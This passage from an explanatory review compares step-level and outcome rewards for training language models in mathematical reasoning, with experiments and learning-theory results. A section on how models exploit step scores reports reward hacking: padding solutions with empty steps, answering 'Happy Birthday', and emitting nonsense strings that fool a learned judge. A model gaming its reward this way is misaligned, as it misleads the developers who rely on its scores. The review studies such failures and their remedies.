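| Five examples, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 3.4 | 12.7 |
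| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 3.8 | 12.9 |

The top two rows show the paper's best-known finding. Answer checking produced nearly as many correct answers as imitation, with only one to four tokens of human labelling per problem instead of hundreds, but its reasoning error rate was much higher. The annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, but imitation had the lower rate whether one objection was enough (18.0 against 31.7 per cent) or both annotators had to object (4.8 against 7.9 per cent).

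This finding concerns showing a model good steps rather than scoring the steps it takes. The bottom two rows come closer to testing step scoring, and they show no visible benefit from the human step labels. Uesato and colleagues had only 9,856 of these labels, on 1,560 solutions, so the test provides little evidence about what more labels would do.

Their best system cut answer error from the previous record of 16.8 per cent to 12.7 per cent, and reasoning error from 14.0 per cent to 3.4 per cent. It learned from human solutions and then from an outcome reward model, without any step labels. Two systems built on other base models held the earlier records, so the kind of feedback explains only part of the improvement.

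### Why the answers matched but the reasoning didn't

A model trained by answer checking can match one trained by imitation on final answers, because most arithmetic mistakes change the final number. But this training doesn't discourage mistakes that leave the answer unchanged. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained by answer checking wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", then doubled the 6 and got 12, the right answer.

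The outcome reward model's labels also came only from final answers, but its predictions agreed with human step labels 85 per cent of the time and with final-answer labels only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that such a model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. It therefore gives low scores to some bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. This would explain why training on its scores reduced reasoning error to 5.5 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for answer checking. The researchers warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics.

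Better reasoning may also make it easier to tell when a model is wrong. When the researchers let an imitation-trained system skip the 30 per cent of problems on which its reward model was least confident, its answer error fell about fivefold, from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent. For a system trained by answer checking, it fell only threefold. On unfamiliar pre-algebra problems, however, all the models got 60 to 70 per cent wrong, with no clear difference between kinds of training.

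### Choosing among finished solutions

In 2023 Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and nearly fifty times as many labelled solutions. Their process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2 per cent of 500 MATH problems, clearly beating both an outcome reward model and a majority vote. Its lead grew when there were more solutions to choose from.

This experiment tested selection, not reinforcement learning. It measured success by the final answer, so it also doesn't show whether the chosen solutions were better reasoned.

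The two reward models had learned from different data as well. The outcome reward model's training set was about ten times larger and consisted of randomly sampled solutions, while most of the process reward model's training solutions were wrong ones picked to fool it. To make a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained much smaller reward models on identical solutions, up to 200 per problem. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large process reward model supplied them. The small models learned from one of three kinds of label:

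- a label for each step up to the first mistake, from the large reward model
- one label for the whole solution, from the large reward model
- one label for the whole solution, from checking the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, and answer checks did noticeably worse than whole-solution labels from the large reward model.

The size of step labels' advantage depends on which whole-solution labels they are compared with. Step labels have two benefits over answer checks: they show where a mistake is, and they don't reward a bad argument that happens to reach the right number. Comparing them with whole-solution labels from the large reward model mostly isolates the first benefit. Lightman and colleagues prefer this baseline because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of lucky answers. But the large model's labels depend on the steps as well as the answer,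 so they aren't strictly outcome feedback. A developer who has only an answer key can't produce such labels, so the comparison with answer checks is more relevant to them.

Lightman and colleagues also tested the large reward models on recent AP exams, which are university-level tests for American school students, and on the AMC, a mathematics competition. The questions were too new to be in the models' training data. Each reward model chose among 100 solutions to each question.

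| Exam | Problems | Process reward model (%) | Outcome reward model (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

The process reward model scored highest on every exam, although its 17.8-point lead over the outcome reward model in calculus is only eight problems. The outcome reward model did worse than a majority vote on all three AP exams.

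These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones from school arithmetic. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. In their small-model experiment, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and as the number of step labels grew, they outperformed outcome labels.

### Step scores as training rewards

Setlur and colleagues report that earlier attempts to use automatically generated step labels in reinforcement learning gained only 1 to 2 per cent over outcome rewards. Their own method adds a reward for progress, measured by a second model's chance of finishing the problem.

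A toy problem illustrates the idea. A small network writes strings of ten numbers and succeeds only if a hidden sequence of five appears. Getting three of the five right earns nothing under outcome rewards but something under progress rewards. The network needed about a tenth as many samples to learn the task with progress rewards as with outcome rewards.

Researchers trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Progress rewards raised the models' accuracy by 11 and 15 per cent from their starting points, and by more than 7 per cent compared with outcome rewards alone. The models also needed about a sixth as many training updates to reach the same accuracy as with outcome rewards. One reason is that a progress reward still encourages the useful steps in a failed attempt. This also kept the models' attempts more varied. Given 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter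 model was less likely to find a correct solution after training on outcomes than before reinforcement learning, but more likely after training with progress rewards.

Both kinds of training used the same answer key but different amounts of computation. The progress scorer learned from more than 300,000 partial solutions, each continued about 20 times. The sixfold saving does not include the computation for these roughly six million continuations.

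PRIME, which derives token rewards from outcome labels, improved a seven-billion-parameter model by 15.1 per cent on average over the version trained only by imitation. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the token rewards, since outcome rewards alone would also have improved the model. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) list PRIME's model at 48.9 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks in *Stop Summation*. They trained the same base model with rewards for final answers alone and got 48.3 per cent. The two models had different training data, so the gap is weak evidence for either method.

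Cheng and colleagues developed PURE, the method that scores a solution by its weakest step. They trained a step scorer on PRM800K's human labels, then used it to train three models on about 8,000 competition problems. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Base model | Before training | Answer rewards | Step rewards | Step rewards, plus answers for a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
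| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

Step rewards alone did about as well as answer rewards, and combining the two did better. But nearly all of the five-point lead in the last row comes from one small competition set, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5 per cent against 60.0. Without that set, the lead over answer rewards is about 0.6 points in the last row and about 3.5 points in the other two. Runs with step rewards took about 30 per cent as many training updates as answer-only runs to reach a given accuracy on MATH problems, but they relied on hundreds of thousands of human step labels that the answer-only runs didn't need.

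The largest gain comes from a very small model. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, July 2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, using the same settings for every kind of reward. Step rewards gave 63.7 per cent accuracy and answer rewards gave 53.8 per cent. Mixing the two gave an accuracy of 61.1 per cent with 90 per cent of the weight on steps, 57.4 per cent with equal weights, and 49.3 per cent with 10 per cent of the weight on steps.

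The model rewarded for steps received more information than the other, though both used about the same amount of computation. Its steps were rewarded for matching calculations in GSM8K's human-written solutions, while the other model's reward depended only on the final number. Each result also comes from a single training run, and a second run might have ranked the mixtures differently.

In the paper's results, step rewards led to less sound reasoning and less appropriate length, the opposite of what its abstract reports. On 45 test questions, 22 per cent of the step-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, against 40 per cent for the model trained on answer rewards and 56 per cent for the untrained model. The step-trained model's solutions also differed most in length from the human ones. The 90 per cent mixture did best, with 60 per cent well formed. These figures are rough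 because there were so few questions, but they suggest that rewarding individual calculations doesn't by itself produce a coherent argument.

### How models exploit step scores

When training adds up the step scores, a model can earn more reward by padding its solutions with unnecessary steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw this happen in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before this training, the model solved 24.9 per cent of MATH problems. Rewarding correct answers raised this to 30.6 per cent, and adding an outcome reward model's scores made no difference. Adding step scores instead cut accuracy to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the data.

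When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula" and many similar steps without doing any of the work. The early steps each scored above 0.9. Later steps were single words or emoji, which scored less but still added to the total. The whole solution scored 146.42, while a correct answer added only 5 in these experiments. Even with the answer reward in place, the model could increase its total reward by continuing to write.

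Charging a fixed penalty per step, or adjusting the total for length, didn't reliably fix this. When Gao and colleagues added repeated steps to correct solutions, the adjusted scores could still favour the padded versions. Two other changes worked better. The first, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and sets anything above zero to zero, so good steps earn nothing and bad steps cost something. The second, called Delta, gives each step the difference between its own score and the next step's. If $p_k$ is the score of step $k$ in a solution with $K$ steps, the rewards are

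$$r_k = p_k - p_{k+1} \ \text{ for } k < K-1, \qquad r_{K-1} = p_{K-1}, \qquad r_K = 0$$

The intermediate scores cancel, so the total is always $p_1$, which can't exceed 1, and adding steps can't raise it. If the steps before the last one score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their rewards are 0.1, −0.15 and 0.95, which add up to 0.9.

Using both changes, Gao and colleagues reached 31.4 per cent. The changes prevented the damage, but the score was less than one percentage point higher than when rewarding answers alone. The difference is about 43 of MATH's 5,000 test problems, or roughly one standard error if the two results are independent.

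Cheng and colleagues tested another remedy, which scores a solution by its weakest step instead of adding up the scores of all its steps. With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 average accuracy had fallen to around 30 per cent, well below its starting level. The scorer had rated planning steps highly and flagged errors in the steps that carried out the solution, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Weakest-step scoring kept training stable for more than 200 updates.

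Around update 270, however, the model began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer rates each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave a harmless opening a high score even when no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that used step scores alone. Their results table reports the best saved version of each model, so it doesn't show this late decline.

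The way steps are compared can create other ways to exploit the reward. In one version of the method, the baseline penalised solutions with more steps, so the model learned to put everything into one enormous step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, reports padding and extremely short solutions, neither of which improved accuracy. Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong model's chance of finishing the problem from there. Their model learned only to rephrase the question, because the strong model could solve it from any phrasing.

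Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, described a more extreme case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025). One language model was being trained to solve mathematics problems, and its reward was the score that a second model, the judge, gave its solutions. The scores suddenly became perfect, but the solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The first model had learned to produce a string that fooled the judge, which had never seen such text in its own training.

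Karpathy thinks step rewards are difficult because partial credit usually requires a learned judge, and a model trained with reinforcement learning will almost always learn to fool one. The judge in his example marked whole solutions, so the example concerns learned judges in general. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, also counted process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts.

### Better judges and shorter runs

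Developers could stop training before the model starts exploiting the judge, and improve the judge in the meantime. Karpathy thinks 10 or 20 training updates against a learned judge may work, but not 100 or 1,000. Developers can also add nonsense such as "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training data with a score of zero. He expects the new judge to have new weaknesses, though perhaps ones that are harder to find.

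Published results suggest that his numbers are too pessimistic for some methods. Cheng and colleagues got more than 200 useful updates from step scores alone, and Setlur and colleagues trained for 5,000 to 10,000 updates against a fixed scorer. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the updates differ in size. Setlur and colleagues used small updates, kept the outcome reward, and penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point. Their progress scores also give little reward for padding, since a step that repeats earlier work barely changes the chance of success.

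A judge that is better at finding ordinary errors won't necessarily resist this kind of exploitation. The scorer that accepted "Happy Birthday" had an F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the previous best that Cheng and colleagues cite. ProcessBench consists of real attempts at problems, while reinforcement learning pushes a model towards text unlike anything in the scorer's training data. Cheng and colleagues suggest using judges that write out their reasoning, and retraining these judges as the model changes, but tested neither idea.

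Checking final answers is the most practical safeguard in these experiments. If answer accuracy falls while step scores rise, the developer knows to stop training. Answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems were also enough to prevent the "Happy Birthday" failure. But in another run with the step rewards doubled, the model began writing long, repetitive solutions that passed the check because they still reached the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Developers would not have this safeguard on tasks without checkable answers.

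### What the comparisons have in common

Few of these experiments give both methods the same labels and the same computation. The table lists the differences. It omits PRIME because its comparison with answer rewards wasn't controlled.

| Experiment | Result for step labels or rewards | Equal labels? | Equal computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, 70 billion parameters | No gain over an outcome reward model | No, 9,856 extra step labels | Roughly |
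| Lightman and colleagues, small reward models | Better selection at every dataset size | Same solutions and, in one comparison, same labeller | Roughly |
| Setlur and colleagues, 2 and 9 billion | More than 7 per cent better | Same answer key | No, millions of extra continuations |
| Gao and colleagues, 1.5 billion | 19 points worse, or 1 point better with both fixes | Same answer key | No, extra continuations to label steps |
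| Cheng and colleagues, 1.5 and 7 billion | About equal alone, better with some answers | No, human step labels | No, an extra scorer |
| Palandye and colleagues, 0.5 billion | 10 points better | No, worked solutions | Roughly |

Step labels help most clearly in choosing among a model's answers, where the model can't adapt to the scorer. In reinforcement learning, their effect on answer accuracy ranges from a large loss to a gain of ten points, and much of that variation comes from how the method combines the step scores. Apart from the 2022 experiment, the reinforcement learning results come from models with at most nine billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in today's strongest systems.

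The evidence that step rewards improve reasoning is weaker than the evidence about their effect on final answers. Uesato and colleagues had people check the models' reasoning. They found large improvements from human demonstrations and from outcome reward models, but could not attribute any improvement to rewarding human-labelled steps. Palandye and colleagues found that reasoning got worse when they rewarded only the steps and improved when they also gave the answer a small weight, but they tested only 45 questions.

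Faster learning is the most consistent benefit. Step rewards cut the number of training updates to about a sixth in one experiment and a third in another. These figures exclude the cost of building the step scorer, so a developer with a good answer key may still spend less in total by rewarding answers alone.

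## How much does theory say the steps are worth?

Learning theory can compare step-level data with final-only data under equal conditions, which few of the experiments did. One result is that a reward for every step is worth little more than a single reward for the total, provided the data cover the right situations. This result concerns scores for steps, so it is compatible with a second result, that showing a learner demonstrations of the steps can cut the number of examples it needs a hundredfold or more.

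### Working out step rewards from totals

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies a learner that has a fixed set of attempts made by an earlier policy and can't make new ones. Each attempt has $H$ steps. At every step the policy is in some state, takes an action, and earns a reward that depends only on that state and action. The learner sees each reward under process feedback, but only their sum, $R$, under outcome feedback.

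Their method converts outcome data into process data. The learner searches a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward rules for the one whose step rewards come closest to adding up to the observed totals:

$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{\text{attempts}} \Big( r(s_1, a_1) + \dots + r(s_H, a_H) - R \Big)^2$$

It fits this rule on half of the attempts, uses the rule to fill in step rewards for the other half, and passes the result to any algorithm that needs step rewards.

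This can work even though a large error in an early step could cancel an opposite error in a later one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a task has two possible openings, A and B, which lead to the same state, and two possible endings, C and D. The totals are 0.7 for A then C, 0.4 for A then D, and 0.5 for B then C. With the same ending, B scores 0.2 less than A, so B then D should score 0.2, even though nobody has tried it. The totals don't show how much of the 0.7 came from A and how much from C, but the learner can choose the best path without that split. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove more generally that if attempts often pass through a shared state, errors before and after that state can't cancel in every combination.

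The guarantee depends on coverage, meaning how well the old attempts represent what a new policy would do. The coverage number $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the new policy reaches a state and takes a given action there, and how often the old policy did. With $n$ attempts and confidence $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated reward of a policy is at most of order

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

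where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward rules in the set.

This $C$ measures coverage of single steps rather than whole attempts, which can make it much smaller. Suppose a task has ten separate two-way choices and the old policy made each at random. The best action at any one step appears in half of the attempts, so $C$ is 2, but the best complete sequence appears in only one attempt in 1,024. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show that coverage of steps is enough for outcome feedback, as it is for process feedback. The usual worry had been that outcome feedback needed coverage of complete sequences.

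### What the bound can hide

They conclude that outcome feedback is statistically no harder than process feedback "up to polynomial factors in horizon" (the number of steps, $H$). Those factors can be large. The error bound grows with $H^{3/2}$ and shrinks with $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the amount of data, so $n$ must grow with $H^3$ to keep the bound constant. If nothing else changes, ten times the steps may need a thousand times the data. Because this is an upper bound, that much data would be enough, but the true requirement could be far lower.

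Coverage can be even harder to achieve when a language model writes token by token, because its state is the whole text so far. Two solutions that differ in one early word never reach the same state again, so the learner can't compare different openings with the same ending. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that covering the steps then essentially means covering whole attempts. Their favorable result applies to language models only if many different texts can count as the same state.

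*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) groups texts by their logical content and still finds that the number of outcomes needed to judge a step grows exponentially with the step's distance from the end. In its model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, so the information that the final outcome gives about a step shrinks by a constant factor per step. In one example, a factory line has a factor of 0.85, and the manufacturer's 10,000 final test results are enough to judge stages up to about 47 steps before the end. By the same formula, ten times as many results would add only about 14 steps. Running many attempts from the same starting point doesn't help much either, because their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of attempts gives no more information than ten independent ones.

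This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because in Emadi's setting $C$ grows exponentially with length. It may also matter less than it seems, because the learner loses little by misjudging an early step that barely affects the final outcome. But that step could become important later, once the model is reliable enough in the remaining steps to benefit from a good start.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also define the outcome as the sum of the step rewards, but a teacher's marks for the steps of a proof don't add up to a verdict on the whole, because a proof is valid only if every step is. Emadi describes a 100-step process in which each step is right 99 per cent of the time. On average 99 steps are right, but the chance that all of them are right is about 37 per cent. A developer can fit a right-or-wrong result into the theorem by setting every reward except the last to zero. But then the process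 data and the outcome data are identical, so the theorem can't show what marks on the earlier steps would add.

Finally, unlike a model in reinforcement learning, the learner in this theorem never makes new attempts. Random attempts at a lock with ten dials, each with two positions, succeed on average once in 1,024 tries. A learner told after each dial whether that dial is right makes at most ten mistakes. Step rewards can therefore help a model find good attempts to learn from, which may be why they sped up training in several experiments. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie leave the study of data collected during training to future work.

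### Rewarding progress or value

The same paper supports rewarding progress, meaning the change in the chance of success, as Setlur and colleagues did. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the advantage function of any policy, which measures this change, can serve as a process reward because a model that maximises it also maximises the original reward. Rewarding the Q-function, the value after each step, can lead to the wrong policy.

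Suppose a safe opening always earns 0.6, while a risky opening earns 1 if the right move follows and 0 otherwise. The policy that supplies the scores always opens safely and would play the wrong move after a risky opening.

| Path | True reward | Sum of values | Sum of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe opening, any move | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = **1.2** | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Risky opening, right move | **1** | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.6 + 1 = **0.4** |
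| Risky opening, wrong move | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.6 + 0 = −0.6 |

Adding up values favours the safe path because it counts the same 0.6 twice. Adding up progress gives the true reward minus 0.6 for every path, so the ranking stays correct. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie construct a case in which using values as rewards loses at least a third of the maximum possible reward.

The result for progress assumes accurate scores. In its guarantee, the effect of scoring errors grows with the number of steps. Any prover would work with perfect scores, but the choice of prover matters in practice because small errors can change the ranking when a very strong or very weak prover puts every score near zero.

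### Learning from complete traces

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, study demonstrations instead of rewards. Their learner tries to copy a next-token generator, a fixed rule $f$ that takes any string of symbols and returns one more. Starting from a prompt $x$, the rule adds its output to the string and repeats this $T$ times:

$$y_i = f(x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, T$$

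The last symbol, $y_T$, is the answer. A training example contains the prompt and either the answer alone or the full trace, $y_1$ to $y_T$. In both cases the learner must predict the answer to new prompts.

One of their constructions makes the difference easy to calculate. The rule contains a secret string of zeros and ones. If the input matches the beginning of the secret, the rule returns the next bit, and otherwise it returns 0. Suppose the secret starts with $T$ zeros, followed by $T$ random bits, and every prompt is a run of between 1 and $T$ zeros, all equally likely. After $T$ steps, a prompt of $k$ zeros leads to bit $k + T$ of the secret. Each prompt's answer is a separate random bit, so knowing one answer doesn't help with the others. A full trace is more useful because it also contains the answers to all the shorter prompts.

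Suppose the learner guesses whenever it hasn't seen the answer. To be right 90 per cent of the time on average, it has to know 80 per cent of the answers. The numbers of random examples this takes are:

| Training data | $T = 10$ | $T = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 16 | 1,609 |
| Full traces | 4 | 4 |

Hanneke and colleagues prove that the number of full traces needed has a limit that doesn't depend on $T$ whenever the class of possible one-step rules has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. An earlier analysis had left open whether the number of traces might grow with the logarithm of $T$.

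With final answers only, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to $T$, but it can grow at almost any slower rate. In the construction above, the VC dimension of the answer-only problem is exactly $T$, so it rises from 10 to 1,000 as $T$ does. For other classes of rules, it grows with the square root of $T$, from 4 to 32, and for some it doesn't grow at all. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no single measure of a class's complexity can both identify every class with slower-than-linear growth and put a useful limit on that growth.

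These results count examples and leave out the work of producing them. At $T = 1{,}000$ the four traces contain 4,000 symbols, while the 1,609 answers contain one symbol each. If you pay per symbol, the traces cost more. The traces are better value when an expert has to work through the steps to reach the answer anyway and can record them with little extra effort.

The main theorem covers alphabets of limited size. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) extends the independence from length to unlimited alphabets and to learners that receive examples one at a time. The extension requires a stricter condition, which limits how many mistakes a learner can be forced to make before it learns the one-step rule.

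Language models also choose their tokens partly at random, so even a full trace shows only one draw from the probabilities at each step. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) shows that the independence from length doesn't carry over in general. Its general guarantee for traces of length $M$ requires the learner to know the one-step probabilities $M$ times more accurately than the final ones. Traces can still help a great deal. For a simple rule that depends on the last $d$ tokens, with traces of length $d^2$, the number of examples needed grows roughly as $d$ with traces and as $d^2$ with only final answers. At $d = 100$, the learner needs about a hundred times fewer traces than final answers, ignoring constants and logarithms.

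### Why the two results are compatible

The results don't conflict even as statements about numbers. A factor of $T$ is a polynomial factor, so "no harder up to polynomial factors" leaves room for a thousandfold difference at a thousand steps. More importantly, the theorems describe different situations:

| | Theorem on step rewards | Theorem on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner sees at each step | A score for the action taken | The correct next symbol |
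| Where the data come from | Fixed attempts, good and bad | Error-free traces of the rule to be learned |
| Main condition | The attempts cover what a new policy would do | The one-step rule is learnable |
| Data needed when the learner sees only the end | At most cubic growth in length, with fixed coverage | Anything from no growth to linear growth |

A demonstration usually contains more information than a score. Suppose a step has 1,000 equally plausible continuations, of which one is good. A demonstration shows the good one immediately, whereas a score shows only whether the continuation the model tried was good, so the model needs about 500 tries on average to find it. If the model has already narrowed the choice to two, one score is as informative as a demonstration. Scores are therefore most valuable to a model that is already fairly competent, and demonstrations to one that would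 rarely find the good step itself. Scores also have an advantage when several continuations are good, because a marker can approve any of them, while a demonstration shows only one.

The theorem on full traces therefore doesn't support hiring people to mark a model's steps, and the theorem on step rewards doesn't count against collecting worked solutions from experts.

### How informative does a trace have to be?

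A trace helps only if it distinguishes the right rule from wrong ones. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how well it does so. They consider every candidate rule that gives wrong answers on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts, and ask how often such a rule would still produce the same trace and the same answer as the true one:

$$I(\varepsilon) = \min_{h \text{ with error above } \varepsilon} -\ln \Pr\big[h \text{ matches the true trace and answer}\big]$$

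If there are $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidates, the number of traces that suffices for confidence $1 - \delta$ is

$$m = \frac{\ln |\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

With final answers only, the denominator is about $\varepsilon$. For a million candidates, 95 per cent confidence and a permitted error of 1 per cent, the learner needs about 1,700 answers. If every bad rule, even one that gets 98 per cent of answers right, produces a different trace on at least half of the prompts, then $I$ is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and 25 traces are enough.

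Traces range from those with no connection to how the rule reaches its answers, which give the learner nothing, to those that each reveal the entire rule. Altabaa and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of examples needed, which depends on $I$ in the same way, so the measure isn't merely a by-product of one learning method.

In this framework, an uninformative trace does no harm as long as some candidate rule fits the data perfectly. Without such a rule, traces can mislead the learner. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which some candidate predicts every answer but none reproduces any of the traces. A learner that tries to match both traces and answers then fails on every example, whichever rule it picks, so it has no basis for choosing and would do better to match the answers alone.

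### A claimed gap of n / ln n

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from May, Guo (2026) claims that training a verifier to judge whether a chain of $n$ steps reaches the right answer requires about $n / \ln n$ times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

The claim depends on a condition called chain non-redundancy, which requires that at least two models in the class give the same answers with the same probabilities but reason differently. That is easy to believe of real language models. The derivation is less convincing. For $m$ examples and a constant $d$ that measures the complexity of the class, the theorem states these two bounds:

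$$\text{error with step labels} \le \frac{d\, n \ln(m/n)}{m}, \qquad \text{error with outcome labels} \ge \frac{d\, n \ln m}{m}$$

The proof sketch combines the two bounds to get the gap. But both bounds are proportional to $n$, so $n$ cancels in their ratio, leaving $\ln m / \ln(m/n)$. For 20 steps and 10,000 examples, this is about 1.5, not 6.7.

Guo also reports an experiment on the MATH problems, where outcome labels required 4.8 times as many examples as process labels. The formula predicts 5.4 for the average chain of 14.3 steps, or 4.1 after adjusting for label errors. The result agrees with the formula, but one average length can't show how the gap grows with length. The $n / \ln n$ rule is best treated as a conjecture. If true, it would still be compatible with the result of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, since it is smaller than a polynomial factor of $n$.

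### When the data are enough but the computation isn't

A learner may have enough examples to identify the right rule and still have no practical way to find it. The standard example is parity, where a rule has a secret set of positions in a string of bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1.

Suppose the string is 10111 and the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4. The answer is 1, which tells the learner only that the secret set contains an odd number of the positions 1, 3, 4 and 5. But suppose the rule also writes down a running tally, which flips whenever it meets a 1 in a secret position:

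| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tally, starting from 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is the position in the secret set? | Yes | Can't tell | Yes | Yes | No |

One tally settles four of the five positions. With random strings of any length, a given position has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of remaining unsettled after ten examples.

If the final answers are always right, the learner can do without the tally by treating each answer as a linear equation and solving the equations together. This stops working if, say, 10 per cent of the answers are wrong. For strings of 300 bits, a few thousand such examples would still be enough in principle to identify the secret set, because the right set matches about 90 per cent of the answers and every wrong set matches about half. But there are $2^{300}$ possible sets, too many to check one by one, and the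 learner can't find the right one by gradual improvement, because a set that is wrong in just one position matches about half of the answers, the same as a set chosen at random.

Computer scientists generally assume that no efficient method exists for this problem, known as learning parity with noise, although nobody has proved it. Doron-Arad and colleagues use the assumption to show that their simple next-token rule is harder to learn from final answers than from full traces. They hide a noisy parity problem in the prompts, so any method that learned efficiently from final answers would also solve the parity problem efficiently. Full traces allow efficient learning because they show the inputs and output of every step, which makes finding the rule a convex optimisation problem, one without misleading local solutions.

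In the parity example, scores could replace the demonstration if the model already wrote a tally. Each entry has only two possible values, so marking an entry wrong reveals the correct value. But somebody first has to give the model the idea of keeping a tally.

Parity is a worst case, chosen because partial knowledge of it is useless. In school arithmetic, by contrast, a model that understands most of the method gets more answers right than one that understands none, so a model can improve gradually from feedback on answers alone.

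### What the theorems leave out

Hanneke and colleagues assume that every trace follows, without error, the rule the learner is trying to copy. They introduce the problem by imagining a student who watches a master mathematician test examples and abandon approaches. In their model, the trace would have to include all of this, because each symbol depends on everything written before it. A polished proof that omits the false starts wouldn't count as a trace, nor would an expert's solution that skips the thought that led to the next line.

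The main theorem also allows only one correct answer to each prompt. Hanneke and colleagues point out that this suits yes-or-no questions better than theorem proving, where many proofs may be valid. Correct steps can vary too. One person might solve the problem about Sam's bread by adding up the sales, and another by subtracting each day's sales from the target. Both are right, but a fixed rule can produce only one trace from a given prompt.

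The theorems' biggest omission is pretraining. They describe a learner that starts with a class of candidate rules and no preference among them, whereas a language model has already read many worked solutions. In the formula of Altabaa and colleagues, cutting the candidates from a million to a thousand reduces the number of answers needed from about 1,700 to 990 and the number of traces from 25 to 15. Both fall by roughly the same proportion, so traces keep their advantage. But pretraining may also teach a model to write the useful steps. If the model then only needs to learn when to use them, a reward for the right answer might be enough.

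## When is it enough to reward outcomes?

When a computer can check the answers, rewarding outcomes has been enough to teach models to reason at length without expert demonstrations. It works less well when a long task ends in a single reward. It helps little with long-range forecasts, philosophy and other questions where nobody can easily check the result.

### How reasoning models came to train on answers

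A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long reasoning trace before it answers. OpenAI released an early version of the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Giambattista Parascandolo, who worked on o1, described its origins the next month in OpenAI's talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). In 2021 he had asked GPT-3 how many kilograms of potatoes a shop sells if it sells 29 seven-kilogram bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon. It answered 46. When he told it to think first, it added 203 and 119 and correctly answered 322.

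Reasoning prompted in this way was short and unreliable. There was also little written reasoning to learn from because, Parascandolo said, "people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere". Partly because of this shortage, OpenAI used reinforcement learning instead, so that the model would develop its own way of reasoning.

Parascandolo's colleague Ahmed El-Kishky said that the resulting traces were longer and better than those a model writes when told to think step by step. o1 corrected its own mistakes and tried another approach when one failed. On the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, o1 scored 83 per cent and GPT-4o about 13 per cent. El-Kishky was comparing two kinds of machine-written trace, so his remarks aren't evidence that reinforcement learning produces better traces than experts would write.

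### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI published little about its rewards, but DeepSeek described its own in detail. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents two models. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without training on worked solutions in between. R1 went through several more stages.

R1-Zero's rewards came from fixed rules. A program compared final answers in mathematics with an answer key and ran code against tests. The model also earned credit for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers, but no reward depended on what the reasoning contained.

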